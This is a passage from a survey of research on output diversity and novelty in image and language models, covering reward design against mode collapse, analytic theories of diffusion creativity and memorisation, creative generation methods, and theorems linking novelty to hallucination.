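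D²-Align trained the generator for 20 steps, while the GRPO methods trained it for 300, so the shorter run could itself have preserved some variety. The last row of the table addresses this by showing DanceGRPO with the learned correction added and the rest of its training unchanged. Variety recovered to at least the original level on every measure, but less than a fifth of DanceGRPO's gain in preference score remained, so the correction seems to work partly by holding back the training.

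Twenty people compared images from five models for 100 prompts and rated D²-Align's best overall 48.2% of the time. In a separate test of tonal diversity, they chose D²-Align 33.7% of the time, the original FLUX 26.7% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%.

### DiverseGRPO's group reward

Liu and colleagues' method, DiverseGRPO, changes the reward so that an image's score depends on the others in its group. A program measures how different the images for one prompt look to people, sorts them into clusters, and gives each image the reward

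quality + 0.7 × √(N / n),

where N is the number of images and n is the size of the image's cluster. If seven of eight elephants face forwards and one stands side-on, the bonus is 0.75 for each front view and 1.98 for the side view.

The formula gives this bonus regardless of quality, so a ruined picture in a cluster of its own would also get 1.98. If quality were scored from 0 to 1, the ruined picture would outscore even a perfect front view. *DivRL* (2026), a method for drawing a given subject in new ways, reduces this risk by letting the model explore freely at first and then removing images that no longer look like the subject.

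DiverseGRPO also changes the penalty for moving away from the original model. In a flow model, the usual KL penalty divides each change by the variance of the noise, so it is weakest in the early steps, where most of the variety arises. DiverseGRPO drops this division and applies the penalty only to the first four steps, so that training can still improve quality in the later ones.

With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and the PickScore reward model, the average perceptual distance between images was 0.152 with the bonus and 0.128 with Flow-GRPO, an increase of 18.8%. Quality was nearly the same (0.884 and 0.881). On FLUX.1-dev, diversity rose 13.9%. So in these tests, the bonus did not increase diversity by producing many ruined images.

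Liu and colleagues ran the Flow-GRPO baseline without its KL penalty because the penalty slows improvements in quality. With it, the baseline would probably have kept more variety. They also don't report the original models' diversity, so their results show that DiverseGRPO slows the collapse but not how much variety it preserves.

### Causes shared with language models

Language and image models can both lose variety when reinforcement learning scores each output alone, and when the reward model is biased. Similar remedies work for both, such as rewarding rare groups of outputs. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) studied a language model that writes prompts for an image model. Changing the language model's reward to favour varied prompts also made the images more varied, while keeping them faithful to the original request.

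Guidance can also make outputs alike, even in a model that has never trained on preferences. The nearest equivalent in a chatbot is a low temperature. Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol introduced an earlier form of guidance in 2021, after finding that simple ways of lowering a diffusion model's temperature gave blurry images. Ho and Salimans then achieved a similar effect without the separate image classifier that the earlier form needed. But a low temperature only makes a language model's likely tokens more likely, whereas guidance extrapolates beyond the model's own prediction, so it can also exaggerate features and oversaturate colours.

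Guidance depends on how a model generates its output, so it can be used for text as well as images. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applies it to models that produce text by removing noise, and *Exploring More to Solve More* (2026) uses a different form of guidance to make such text more diverse.

Guidance and reinforcement learning may both reduce an image model's variety at the same time. Liu and colleagues tested their trained models with guidance weights of 3.5 and 4.5, so the sameness they measured probably came from both. A user can lower the guidance weight for the next picture, but that does not reverse the changes reinforcement learning has made to the model's parameters.

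## Can an image model make something unlike its training images?

In theory, a diffusion model that met its training objective perfectly could only reproduce its training images. With a finite training set, the best possible estimate of the clean image behind a noisy mixture is a weighted average of the training images xᵢ:

best estimate = Σ wᵢ xᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖x_t − α_t xᵢ‖² / (2σ_t²)),

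where x_t is the mixture, and α_t and σ_t are the amounts of image and noise in it. Suppose the training set contains two one-pixel images, black (−1) and white (+1), and the mixture is 0.2. With α at 0.8 and σ at 0.6, the white image has 71% of the weight. Near the end of sampling, with α at 0.98 and σ at 0.2, it has more than 99.99%. The estimate settles on a single training image, and the sampler ends there.

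Real models do produce new images, so their networks must fall short of this optimum in a useful way.

### New images from old patches

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, trace the shortfall to two properties of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. The first is locality, which means that each output pixel depends only on a window of nearby pixels. The second is equivariance, which means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount.

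Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best estimate a network can make under these limits. The formula keeps its form, but each pixel now has its own set of weights, based on comparisons of small patches instead of whole images. Distant parts of a picture can therefore end up matching different training images. With locality alone, a patch from a training image could appear only in its original position, but equivariance lets it appear anywhere in the new image.

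The simplest example has a training set of one all-black image and one all-white image. With windows of 3 × 3 pixels, every pixel in a finished picture must be black or white and match the majority colour in its window. Stripes two pixels wide pass this test, because each window has six pixels of the central colour and three of the other, but stripes one pixel wide fail. In a picture 32 pixels wide whose edges wrap around, the rule allows about 4.9 million patterns of vertical stripes alone.

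Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory by giving their formula and trained networks the same starting noise and comparing the resulting images. They used four collections of small pictures: handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects and faces. For the best-matching type of network on each collection, the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. The formula's one adjustable part is the window size at each noise level, which they set by measuring the trained networks.

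The window shrinks to less than about five pixels late in sampling, so pixels in one part of the picture develop into a leg regardless of how many legs there are elsewhere. This explains why the networks sometimes drew trousers with three legs, and the formula produced the same mistakes.

Many image generators also use attention, which connects distant parts of an image. For one such network, the median r² fell to 0.77, still above the 0.48 for a formula that only memorises. The network often seemed to turn the predicted mosaic of patches into a coherent object. Recombining patches therefore explains small convolutional models well, but only part of what networks with attention do. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the theory to models that build images from discrete tokens.

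### The roles of data and architecture

Locality may come partly from the training data. According to the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), Lukoianov and colleagues found in 2025 that a simple linear filter, calculated from correlations between pixels in the training set, relies on nearby pixels much as a trained network does. Edits to the training images that changed those correlations, though too slight to see, also changed which pixels a network relied on.

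In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) argue that neither locality nor data is enough. They trained several versions of a standard network on the same 1,000 photos of faces. The usual version, which shrinks the image three times before enlarging it again, produced new and fairly realistic faces. A version that shrinks it four times, and so has a larger window, mostly copied training photos. A version that shrinks it twice produced badly distorted faces. Reducing the network's capacity without changing the window size made the faces blurry. Useful novelty therefore seems to require an architecture that suits the data.

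Other evidence shows that the new images reflect patterns across the whole dataset. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models trained on separate parts of a dataset turned the same starting noise into nearly identical images. Models that share no training images are unlikely to produce the same picture by copying. But this also means an image can be new relative to the training data and still be what any similar model would have made.

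### When copying begins

Training time also matters. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photos of faces. They counted a generated image as a copy if the average ratio of its distance from the nearest training image to its distance from the second nearest was below one third.

Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training photos. Copies of those photos appeared later, after about 300 steps per photo. By that rule, copying would begin after about 300,000 steps with 1,000 photos and 3 million steps with 10,000. A developer who stops training after quality levels off but before copying begins gets good images without copies.

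Training on more photos delayed copying even when every step used the entire training set, so repeating each photo less often does not fully explain the delay. Bonnaire and colleagues explain that networks first learn smooth patterns, which are similar for any large sample of faces, and only later learn the fine irregularities specific to individual photos. Larger networks reached both stages sooner.

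This test would miss some copying, because a mosaic of exact patches from many photos could pass. A model trained on a large dataset can also still copy whole images. Bonnaire and colleagues cite studies in which Stable Diffusion and DALL·E reproduced some of their training images.

### Art that fits no known style

All these new images are by-products of training a model to imitate. *CAN* (Elgammal, Liu and colleagues, 2017) instead trains a model partly to depart from its training data. Its Creative Adversarial Network builds on the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a discriminator network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones while a generator network learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real.

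CAN's discriminator also learned to sort 75,753 paintings into 25 styles, such as Baroque and Pop Art. The generator had to make images that the discriminator accepted as art but could not assign to a style. The penalty for having a recognisable style is

−Σ [(1/K) log p_k + (1 − 1/K) log(1 − p_k)],

where K is the number of styles and p_k is the probability the discriminator gives to style k. If all 25 styles are equally likely, the penalty is 4.2. If one has a probability of 99% and the others share the rest, it is 11.9.

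Elgammal and colleagues asked people whether an artist or a computer had made each image. The images included Abstract Expressionist paintings and works from Art Basel 2016, a contemporary art fair. The table shows how often people chose "artist".

| Images | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| CAN | 53% | 75% |
| Ordinary GAN | 35% | 65% |
| Abstract Expressionist | 85% | 85% |
| Art Basel 2016 | 41% | 48% |

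In the second test, people rated each image for qualities such as novelty and complexity before answering. CAN's images were the same in both tests, so the 22-point rise shows that this measure is unstable. (The ordinary GAN's images had a higher resolution in the second test.) Passing for an artist's work is also weak evidence of novelty because, as Elgammal and colleagues point out, a perfect copyist would do even better.

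The penalty itself had a modest effect in a separate comparison. Art history students saw pairs of images, one from CAN and one from a version that learned about styles without the penalty. They judged CAN's image more novel 59% of the time and more appealing 60% of the time.

### A new kind of pet

Richardson, Goldberg and colleagues (2023), in *ConceptLab*, look for unusual members of a category. To invent a pet, their method learns the embedding of a made-up word, v, that can stand in a prompt such as "a photo of a v". CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same embedding space, measures how well the result matches other words. Training minimises

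loss = S(known pets, v) + λ(1 − S("pet", v)),

where S is similarity. The first term pushes v away from words such as "cat", "dog" and "hamster", and the second keeps it close to "pet". To stop v from settling on one animal while avoiding the rest, S for the known pets is the mean of its average and highest values.

Every 250 steps, the program generates an image and asks a vision-language model (a model that answers questions about pictures) what kind of pet the image shows. If the answer is "rabbit", the program adds "rabbit" to the list of known pets.

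The table applies the loss to three possible results, with invented similarities. The lowest loss wins.

| Result | Similarity to "pet" | Similarity to known pets | Loss, λ = 0.1 | Loss, λ = 1 | Loss, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.28 | 0.265 | 0.337 | 0.985 | **7.465** |
| Unfamiliar furry animal | 0.26 | 0.185 | 0.259 | **0.925** | 7.585 |
| Teapot | 0.10 | 0.075 | **0.165** | 0.975 | 9.075 |

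The teapot scores best when the push away from known pets dominates, because it resembles no animal, and the cat scores best when the pull towards "pet" dominates, because it is such a typical pet. Richardson and colleagues saw both failures and used a λ of 1. The pull alone also caused a failure when the similarity scores had no limits. The model began writing the category's name in the image, which raised the image's similarity to the word without producing the object.

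Thirty people rated images from 1 to 5 for how well they fitted a category while avoiding its listed members. ConceptLab scored 3.77, while two image models with ordinary negative prompts, which list things to avoid, scored 1.90 and 1.79. When the negative prompt listed cats and dogs, those models still tended to draw dogs. ConceptLab performed poorly on fish and aeroplanes, often because the vision-language model gave overly specific names, such as a particular model of aircraft.

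### Steering away from typical examples during sampling

ConceptLab needs several minutes of training for each new concept. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (Golan, Nitzan and colleagues, 2025) instead steers the image model while it generates the picture. At each step, a vision-language model identifies what the blurry estimate of the final image shows. The program adds the answer to a list of things to avoid, which replaces the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance. If the early estimate looks like a cat, the next step moves the image away from cats, while the prompt "new type of pet" pulls it towards a pet.

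The list of types to avoid has to grow in response to the image. GPT-4o could not name the specific type of object in 40% of the method's images across four categories. That share was 10% with a fixed list of 28 common types. It was 6% when the program kept only the latest answer, because the image could drift back to a type it had already avoided.

In one study, 25 participants rated images from 1 to 5 for novelty and for validity, meaning how clearly the object still belonged to its category.

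| Method | Novelty | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, asked for something new | 1.75 | 4.89 |
| GPT-4o, asked for something new | 2.13 | 4.79 |
| ConceptLab | 3.50 | 3.95 |
| Adaptive negative prompting | 4.55 | 4.50 |

ConceptLab scored lower on validity because it produced objects such as cups with nowhere to put a drink. Its images may also have been worse because it used an older image model, Kandinsky 2.1, whereas Golan and colleagues normally use Stable Diffusion 3.5. GPT-4o could not classify about 87% of 100 pet images from the new method. A shapeless blob would also be hard to classify, so the claim that the method makes unusual members of a category depends on its high validity ratings.

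### Aiming for improbable images

Naming what to avoid is hard for a category such as aliens, which has no familiar types. Song and Elgammal (2026), in *Creative Image Generation with Diffusion Models*, instead push the model away from its whole range of usual images. They sample 5,000 image embeddings for a plain prompt and fit a bell-shaped distribution G to them. They then train the model to minimise log G(e), where e is the embedding of a new image, so less probable images have a lower loss.

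Two constraints limit how far the image can drift from its category. An anchor loss keeps its embedding close to that of the category's name, and every 25 steps a vision-language model checks whether the picture still shows the right kind of object. If the check fails, the run stops.

With both checks off, people's creativity ratings for aliens rose from 1 to about 4 out of 5 as training continued, then fell to 0, which meant the image was no longer an alien. With only the anchor loss, a search for new fruit produced a human figure decorated with small fruit motifs. The motifs kept the embedding close to "fruit", much as a written label could.

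People found the method's images more creative than ConceptLab's in all eight categories tested, choosing them 70.8% of the time for aliens and 75% for vehicles. They were not asked whether the objects still belonged to their categories. When the method changed only the embedding of the word "pet", it tended to distort the animal or leave it ordinary.

*Imaginative Generative AI* (Farnia, Goli and Gohari, 2026) sets an objective for a model's output as a whole, which is to stay as close as possible to a reference distribution while reaching a chosen level of diversity, measured by the logarithm of the Vendi score. The paper calls the diversity of the real data the "entropy wall" and describes output more diverse than that as imaginative.

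However, a model can pass the wall without making a new kind of image. Suppose 90% of the training images show cats and 10% show dogs, and the two are unrelated in the embedding space. Their Vendi score is 1.38, while an even split scores 2, so just drawing more dogs would count as imaginative. Farnia and colleagues' examples do show skyscrapers with increasingly unusual structures, but the score alone can't distinguish a new design from a better balance of old ones.

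### Can a model invent a style?

Some of these methods can also find styles. When Richardson and colleagues replaced "pet" with "painting", ConceptLab found several distinctive painting styles that it could apply to different subjects. *A Style is Worth One Code* (2025) turns each numerical code into a visual style, which anyone can reproduce by entering the same code. A style can therefore be both unfamiliar and consistent enough to reuse.

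Showing that such a style has lasting value is harder. People can tell from a picture whether an unfamiliar animal would pass as a pet, but the importance of a style such as Impressionism also depends on what later artists did with it. Elgammal and colleagues note that a common definition of creativity requires work to be influential as well as novel, but they tested only novelty and appeal. They also leave open whether people preferred CAN's images to the Art Basel works because of old-fashioned tastes. If so, high ratings could count against a style being new. Stronger evidence would be artists choosing to develop a model's style over several years, which a short rating study can't measure.

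## Does more novelty bring more factual errors?

A model can invent things when it draws an imaginary animal or writes a story about one, because neither is a claim about the world. When it answers a factual question, anything it invents is an error. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a fluent but false statement presented as fact. Some requests need both invention and accuracy. For example, a proposal for a new drug can be speculative, but its claims about existing drugs have to be true.

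Sampling less likely continuations can produce both inventions and errors. Suppose a model gives the same probabilities to the next word in two sentences:

| "The capital of Australia is …" | "The dragon's scales were …" | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | green | 90% | 69% |
| Sydney | copper | 8% | 21% |
| Melbourne | tweed | 2% | 10% |

Raising the temperature to 2 increases the chance of an unusual dragon from 10% to 31%, and the chance of a wrong capital by the same amount.

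Novelty adds fewer errors when a question has many right answers. In the earlier test of naming US states, for example, verbalized sampling greatly increased variety with little loss of accuracy. Novelty can even reduce errors when the model's most likely answer is a common misconception. It reduces accuracy most when there is one right answer and the model already favours it.

### Learning from valid examples alone

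Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study the problem as a game. A language here is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all true statements. An adversary secretly picks one language from a known list, which may be infinite, and reveals its strings one by one in any order. After each string, an algorithm outputs one that the adversary has not yet revealed, and gets no feedback on whether its output was right. The algorithm succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to the secret language.

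Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one algorithm succeeds for every such list. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that for many lists, no algorithm can reliably work out which language the adversary chose. Generating valid strings is therefore easier than identifying the language. Every output is also absent from the examples, so novelty in this limited sense does not conflict with validity. The difficulty is covering the whole range of valid outputs, known as breadth.

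A simplified version of an example in the paper shows why. Suppose the secret language is either all the integers or all the integers from some starting point upwards. If −5 is the lowest example so far, every integer above it belongs to the language, but −6 may not. An algorithm that only counts upwards from −5 never makes a mistake, but it misses infinitely many valid numbers if the language is all the integers. An algorithm that tries lower numbers will be wrong if the language starts at −5. More examples can't show which kind of language it is, because there will always be a lowest example so far.

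Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that this conflict is general. If no algorithm can identify the languages on a list, then no model that writes one token at a time can eventually avoid all invalid strings while remaining able to produce every valid one. The outputs of such a model would match the secret language exactly, so a program could identify the language by checking which strings the model can produce, which contradicts the assumption. For models whose range of outputs eventually stops changing, the result holds even if they are allowed to miss any finite number of valid strings.

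Partial breadth is easier to achieve. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) describes its authors' earlier proof that one algorithm can eventually avoid errors and still cover half of the secret language, whatever the list. Coverage is measured along a fixed ordering of the strings, such as from most to least common. Even an algorithm that knew the language could not guarantee more than half, because the adversary can reveal the other strings first. By this measure, not knowing the language does not reduce the coverage an algorithm can guarantee.

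But an average can hide large gaps. A set that leaves out the numbers from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ + k, for every k, still contains almost all whole numbers, but its gaps grow without limit. Kleinberg and Wei prove that for some lists, any algorithm that eventually stops making errors must leave ever larger regions almost empty. A language model with such a gap might cover most subjects well and hardly cover one at all. Their later paper, *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), shows that when strings lie along a line, the best coverage an algorithm can guarantee in every large region ranges from zero to one half, depending on the list. When strings have two or more coordinates, as embeddings do, the best algorithm for one possible language may do worse on another.

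Tolerating more errors does not always increase coverage. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) allow an algorithm to keep making errors forever, up to a fixed rate. They construct collections of languages where the algorithm needs a given error rate to succeed at all, but a higher rate would not let it cover more. Each of these collections contains too many languages to fit in even an infinite list.

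### What the theorems leave open

These theorems assume that the algorithm has only valid examples and no way to check its outputs. With a reliable check, there is no conflict, because a program could go through every possible string and output only those that pass. Kalavasis and colleagues show that labelled examples of invalid strings also make full breadth possible for every list, and suggest that human feedback in post-training can provide such examples. But real feedback is limited and sometimes wrong, so the guarantee does not extend to chatbots.

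The theorems also allow the worst possible order of examples and put no limit on how long an algorithm takes to stop making errors. They show that some conflicts exist but cannot predict how often a particular model will be wrong.

According to other theorems, some hallucination is inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) shows that for any set of models that a program can list, there is a set of questions and correct answers on which every model makes at least one mistake. This result applies equally to dull and inventive models, so it doesn't show that novelty adds errors.

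To explain CreativityNeuro's loss of usefulness, Schapiro and colleagues cite Lav Varshney's 2019 work on the limits of creativity, which concerns usefulness rather than truth. A limit of this kind is the greatest average novelty possible at each level of usefulness. Requiring more usefulness can rule out options but never add any, so the maximum novelty falls or stays the same.

Suppose there are three uses for a brick, with invented scores:

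| Use | Novelty | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Doorstop | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Red paint | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Brick soup | 0.9 | 0 |

The highest possible average novelty is 0.9 with no minimum for average usefulness, 0.5 with a minimum of 0.8, and 0.1 with a minimum of 0.9. But a model that alternates between the doorstop and the soup averages 0.5 for novelty and only 0.45 for usefulness. Switching to red paint would raise its average usefulness to 0.8 without reducing its novelty.

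A model can therefore improve on one measure without losing on the other, unless it has already reached the limit. The trade-off in Schapiro and colleagues' unchanged models, a correlation of −0.49, describes only the answers those models gave, and better answers may have been possible. The limit also applies only to a fixed set of options, so it can shift when a model learns something new.

### Shared parts inside a model

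In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) looked for a direct link between creativity and error inside two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer of these models contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a larger block called an MLP, which processes each token separately. The team treated each head and each quarter of an MLP as one component, and disabled components one at a time by replacing a component's output with its average value (mean ablation).

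The team disabled each component and measured how far two scores fell, to find which components matter for creative writing. One score was surprise, the average distance in meaning between consecutive sentences of a short story. The other was GPT-4's assessment of stories written under increasingly detailed constraints. The team ranked the components by the drop in each score, combined the two rankings, and kept the top ten components for each model.

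They then disabled these components, again one at a time, while the models answered 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 2,000 real search queries from Natural Questions. Disabling some of the ten raised accuracy by clearly more than disabling any one of 200 randomly chosen components typically did. With one component disabled, for example, Llama correctly placed the solar system's largest volcano on Mars instead of Venus. The models' ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed, and their answers stayed about the same length, so neither general damage nor shorter answers explains the gains.

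A second experiment both raised and lowered the models' creativity. The team averaged each model's internal activity while it wrote creative stories and subtracted the average for plain stories on the same words. Adding this difference to the model's activity pushes it towards creative writing, and subtracting it pushes it away. The table shows the strongest pushes, with one figure for each model.

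| Push | Correct trivia answers | Surprise in stories |
|---|---|---|
| Away from creativity | 54.2% and 50.0% | 0.039 and 0.058 |
| None | 50.2% and 45.0% | 0.051 and 0.079 |
| Towards creativity | 44.0% and 33.8% | 0.057 and 0.083 |

The higher accuracy in the top row is good evidence of a causal link, since a push that merely damaged the model would lower accuracy in either direction. But pushing towards creativity achieved little. In one model, surprise rose by 5% while the number of correct answers fell by a quarter. At some weaker settings, both surprise and accuracy were lower than with no push.

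The direction for creativity was also similar to the direction from correct to incorrect trivia answers, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama. Glazer and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is built into how these models represent and generate text.

The evidence supports a partial overlap between the components important for creative writing and those that cause factual errors better than it supports a fixed trade-off. The paper reports only the top-ten components whose accuracy gains stood out from those of random components. Its examples of corrected answers come from four components in Llama and five in Qwen. If the others made no clear difference to accuracy, a component can be important for creative writing without causing factual errors.

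The steering results may have another explanation. The creative prompts included an instruction to avoid the most obvious storyline, so a story containing "petrol", "diesel" and "pump" could not be about filling up a vehicle. The steering direction may therefore partly represent avoiding the obvious. That would explain the errors on trivia questions, where the obvious answer is usually right.

The scores are also imperfect. A story that jumps between unrelated subjects can earn a high surprise score, although Glazer and colleagues cite evidence that the score agrees well with expert judgements. Factual answers counted as right only if they exactly matched an accepted answer. Asked for the decade in which the New Model Army was created, Qwen first gave "1645", which counted as wrong, and then "1640s", which counted as right. Some of the gain may therefore come from better-formatted answers.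 The team also tested only two models, both small and from 2024.

### Do methods that reduce errors also reduce creativity?

If creativity and error always rose and fell together, any method that reduced errors would also make a model less creative. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, tested three methods on models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters:

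- Chain of Verification (CoVe) makes the model draft an answer, write and answer questions that test the draft, and then revise it.
- Decoding by Contrasting Layers (DoLa) subtracts an earlier layer's token scores from those of a later layer, to emphasise what the model adds in between.
- Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds relevant documents to the prompt.

The table shows the change in each creativity score compared with the same model without the method. The programming score is the share of techniques in a program that do not appear in about 30 human solutions to the same problem. The story score measures variety of wording.

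| Method | New programming techniques | Variety of wording in stories |
|---|---|---|
| CoVe | −3% to +12.5%, mostly higher | +2% to +8% |
| DoLa | −2.5% to +3%, mostly lower | −8% to −2% |
| RAG | −5% to +3% | Not tested |

CoVe usually increased creativity, while DoLa usually reduced it slightly. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that CoVe's questions lead the model to consider alternatives to its first idea. RAG might have had more effect with documents closer in style to the programming problems, which were written as little stories, while the documents were mostly technical tutorials.

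Neither test includes factual questions, so these results don't show how many errors each method would prevent. The programming score also counts unusual techniques in programs that fail. A separate score for correct programs that obeyed all the constraints hardly changed with any of the methods.

Banerjee and colleagues also found that activity in the early layers best predicted whether a program would use new techniques. DoLa may reduce creativity because it subtracts the output of such layers. When the team strengthened the layers most associated with creativity and weakened those least associated with it, the models used more new techniques and solved at least as many programming problems correctly.

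### Connections that are both unusual and true

Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) use CREATE, a benchmark of 931 questions, to test novelty and factual accuracy together. Each question asks for as many connections as possible between two things. For example, one asks how the racing driver Sebastian Vettel is connected to someone who has been a partner of Kelly Piquet. One answer is that Vettel drove for Toro Rosso, as did Max Verstappen, Piquet's partner.

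An LLM judge checks whether each link is true and scores it from 1 to 5, with higher scores for links that fewer people or things share. Belonging to the same team therefore scores more than having the same nationality. A connection gets the score of its weakest link, or 0 if any link is false. The benchmark then calculates

creative utility = Σ γⁱ⁻¹ × qualityᵢ × distanceᵢ,

where distance is measured from the most similar connection already counted (1 for the first), and γ is a patience setting that gives later connections less weight. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a model finds connections with qualities of 5, 4 and 4. The second is unrelated to the first, but the third is nearly the same as the first, with a distance of 0.2. The total is 5 + 3.6 + 0.65, or about 9.2. If the second connection is false, the total falls to 5.7.

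To study how requiring accuracy affects creative utility, Wadhwa and colleagues first counted all connections, true or false, and then gradually raised the share of links that had to be true. Creative utility fell as the filter became stricter. Some fall was inevitable, because a filter can only remove connections. The fall also does not show that unusual connections are more often false than ordinary ones.

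When false links were allowed, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, came close behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. When every link had to be true, the open models fell far behind, so a large part of their apparent creativity had depended on false links.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest among the leading models, partly because it tended to avoid answers that might be false. Verbalized sampling had little effect on accuracy in short factual questions, but on this test it produced very few connections that were both valid and true.

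Asking for many answers can also lead a model to make things up. One open model was asked to connect the actor David Koechner with someone born in Newport Beach but did not come up with anyone suitable. In its reasoning, it drafted connections through an "Unknown Actor X" and other placeholders before writing that it needed real people.

Requiring accuracy probably removes less novelty than the judge's results suggest. In a check of 346 links, the judge rejected 94% of the false ones but also 23% of the true ones, often because they involved obscure people or things. If such mistakes were independent, a connection with three true links would pass only about 46% of the time. Unusual connections are likely to depend on obscure facts, so the judge may reject many of the answers that CREATE is meant to reward.

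### Generating freely and then checking

Some of the increase in errors seems inherent in producing more novelty. When a question has one right answer and the model already favours it, making other answers more likely adds errors. A model trained only on valid examples also cannot always cover every valid output without risking invalid ones. But much of the increase depends on the method, and checking outputs after generation can remove errors without making the model less inventive.

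*Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to separate the two stages. It argues that detailed information about a task steers a model's research proposals towards the same familiar approaches. If the best ideas lie elsewhere, withholding some of that information should improve the best proposal in a batch of fixed size, though someone still has to recognise that proposal.

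The quality of the check matters more as generation becomes freer. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of true claims and 10% of false ones:

| True claims among 100 generated | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 38 | 6 | 86% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9 | 51% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 9.9 | 9% |

The checker is equally good in every row, but a claim it approves is much less likely to be true when most of the claims it checks are false. FunSearch avoided this problem because its check of cap sets was exact. For most factual claims, the check is another model or a search for evidence, and either can be wrong. A stricter checker would accept fewer false claims, but like the judge in CREATE, it might also reject true ones that are obscure.

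## Can one model be inventive on request and predictable otherwise?

Checking can remove errors after a model has generated freely, but some requests need no variety in the first place. These four call for different amounts and kinds of it:

| Request | What should stay the same | What can usefully vary |
|---|---|---|
| When was Albert Einstein born? | The date | Only the wording |
| Prove that the square root of 2 is irrational. | The conclusion, and the validity of every step | The method of proof |
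| Write a story about a beekeeper. | The subject | Plot, characters, setting and tone |
| Should voting be compulsory? | The facts | The viewpoints |

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests into eight categories by what a user would count as a meaningful difference between two answers. The categories include questions with many correct answers, random choices such as a dice roll, and practical design problems.

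Variety can also appear within an answer instead of between answers. A model asked about compulsory voting could take a different side each time or cover several views every time. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) notes that current models tend to cover several views. Such answers score low on measures of variety that compare whole answers, but they are more useful to someone who asks only once.

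Dhingra groups tasks into four contexts. Variation is usually a fault in the epistemic context (facts and reasoning) and the safety context, but usually a benefit in the interactional context (usefulness and creativity) and the societal context (fair representation of groups and views). One request can belong to several contexts. When someone asks how to manage severe chronic pain, the facts about drugs and safe doses should never change, but the range of treatments should be wide. The contexts can also conflict. Leaving a patient's age and race out of a medical answer can avoid stereotypes but make a diagnosis less accurate. Dhingra identifies such conflicts but does not say how to resolve them.

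Dhingra treats divergent reasoning in proofs as a risk to reliability, whereas Jain and colleagues want different methods that reach the same answer. Jain and colleagues' view fits proofs better, since two different proofs can both be correct.

### Telling the model what to vary

Jain and colleagues turn their categories into a prompting method. The model first classifies the request, and the program then adds an instruction about what should differ, such as the solution method for a mathematics problem or the genre and point of view for a story. When a question had one right answer, general requests for variety produced about two different answers in a set of five. With the new instructions, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently gave only one answer. On mathematics problems, the new instructions produced two or three distinct methods, while general requests did not vary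 the method.

To test the categories, the team asked people who didn't know them whether pairs of answers differed meaningfully. LLM judges that knew the categories had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the majority verdicts. The correlation was 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.63 for vocabulary. The study left out mathematics because the participants lacked the training to judge it.

Jain and colleagues also argue that the trade-off between diversity and quality may come from measuring both badly. When they measured GPT-4o's diversity by vocabulary and its quality with a reward model, more diversity came with much lower quality. When they used category-aware judges and a quality checklist for each prompt, the loss in quality was negligible. But a five-point checklist score may be too coarse to show small losses. The judges also looked for the differences the instructions had asked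 for, which favours the method.

### Numbered roles in MoDA

A developer can also train a model to become more varied only when it receives a signal. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) does this with MoDA, a method that puts a short instruction such as "You are role 3" before the user's request. The roles have no descriptions. In training, the model answers each request once in each of six roles, and GRPO compares the six answers. Without a role instruction, the model is meant to answer as usual.

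An answer's reward is

quality + 100 × gate × distance − penalties,

where the distance is half of one minus the cosine similarity to the nearest of the other five answers. If two roles give the same answer, both get a distance of 0. The penalties discourage long answers, changes of language and formatting faults, which are common ways of gaming diversity rewards.

The gate is 1 if a reward model's score for the answer reaches a threshold and 0 if it does not. To set the threshold for each prompt, the program scores five answers from the starting model and calculates

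threshold = lowest score + α × (highest score − average score).

If the lowest, average and highest scores are 2, 5 and 7, and α is 0.5, the threshold is 3. An answer can therefore be clearly worse than the starting model's average and still receive the distance bonus. Setting the threshold separately for each prompt avoids holding easy and hard requests to the same standard, but it does not guarantee that quality will be maintained.

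The table shows results for Qwen3-8B without written reasoning. The diversity figures come from open-ended requests not used in training, with roles on for MoDA. Accuracy is the average across seven general benchmarks, with roles off.

| Model | Mean embedding distance | Vendi score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
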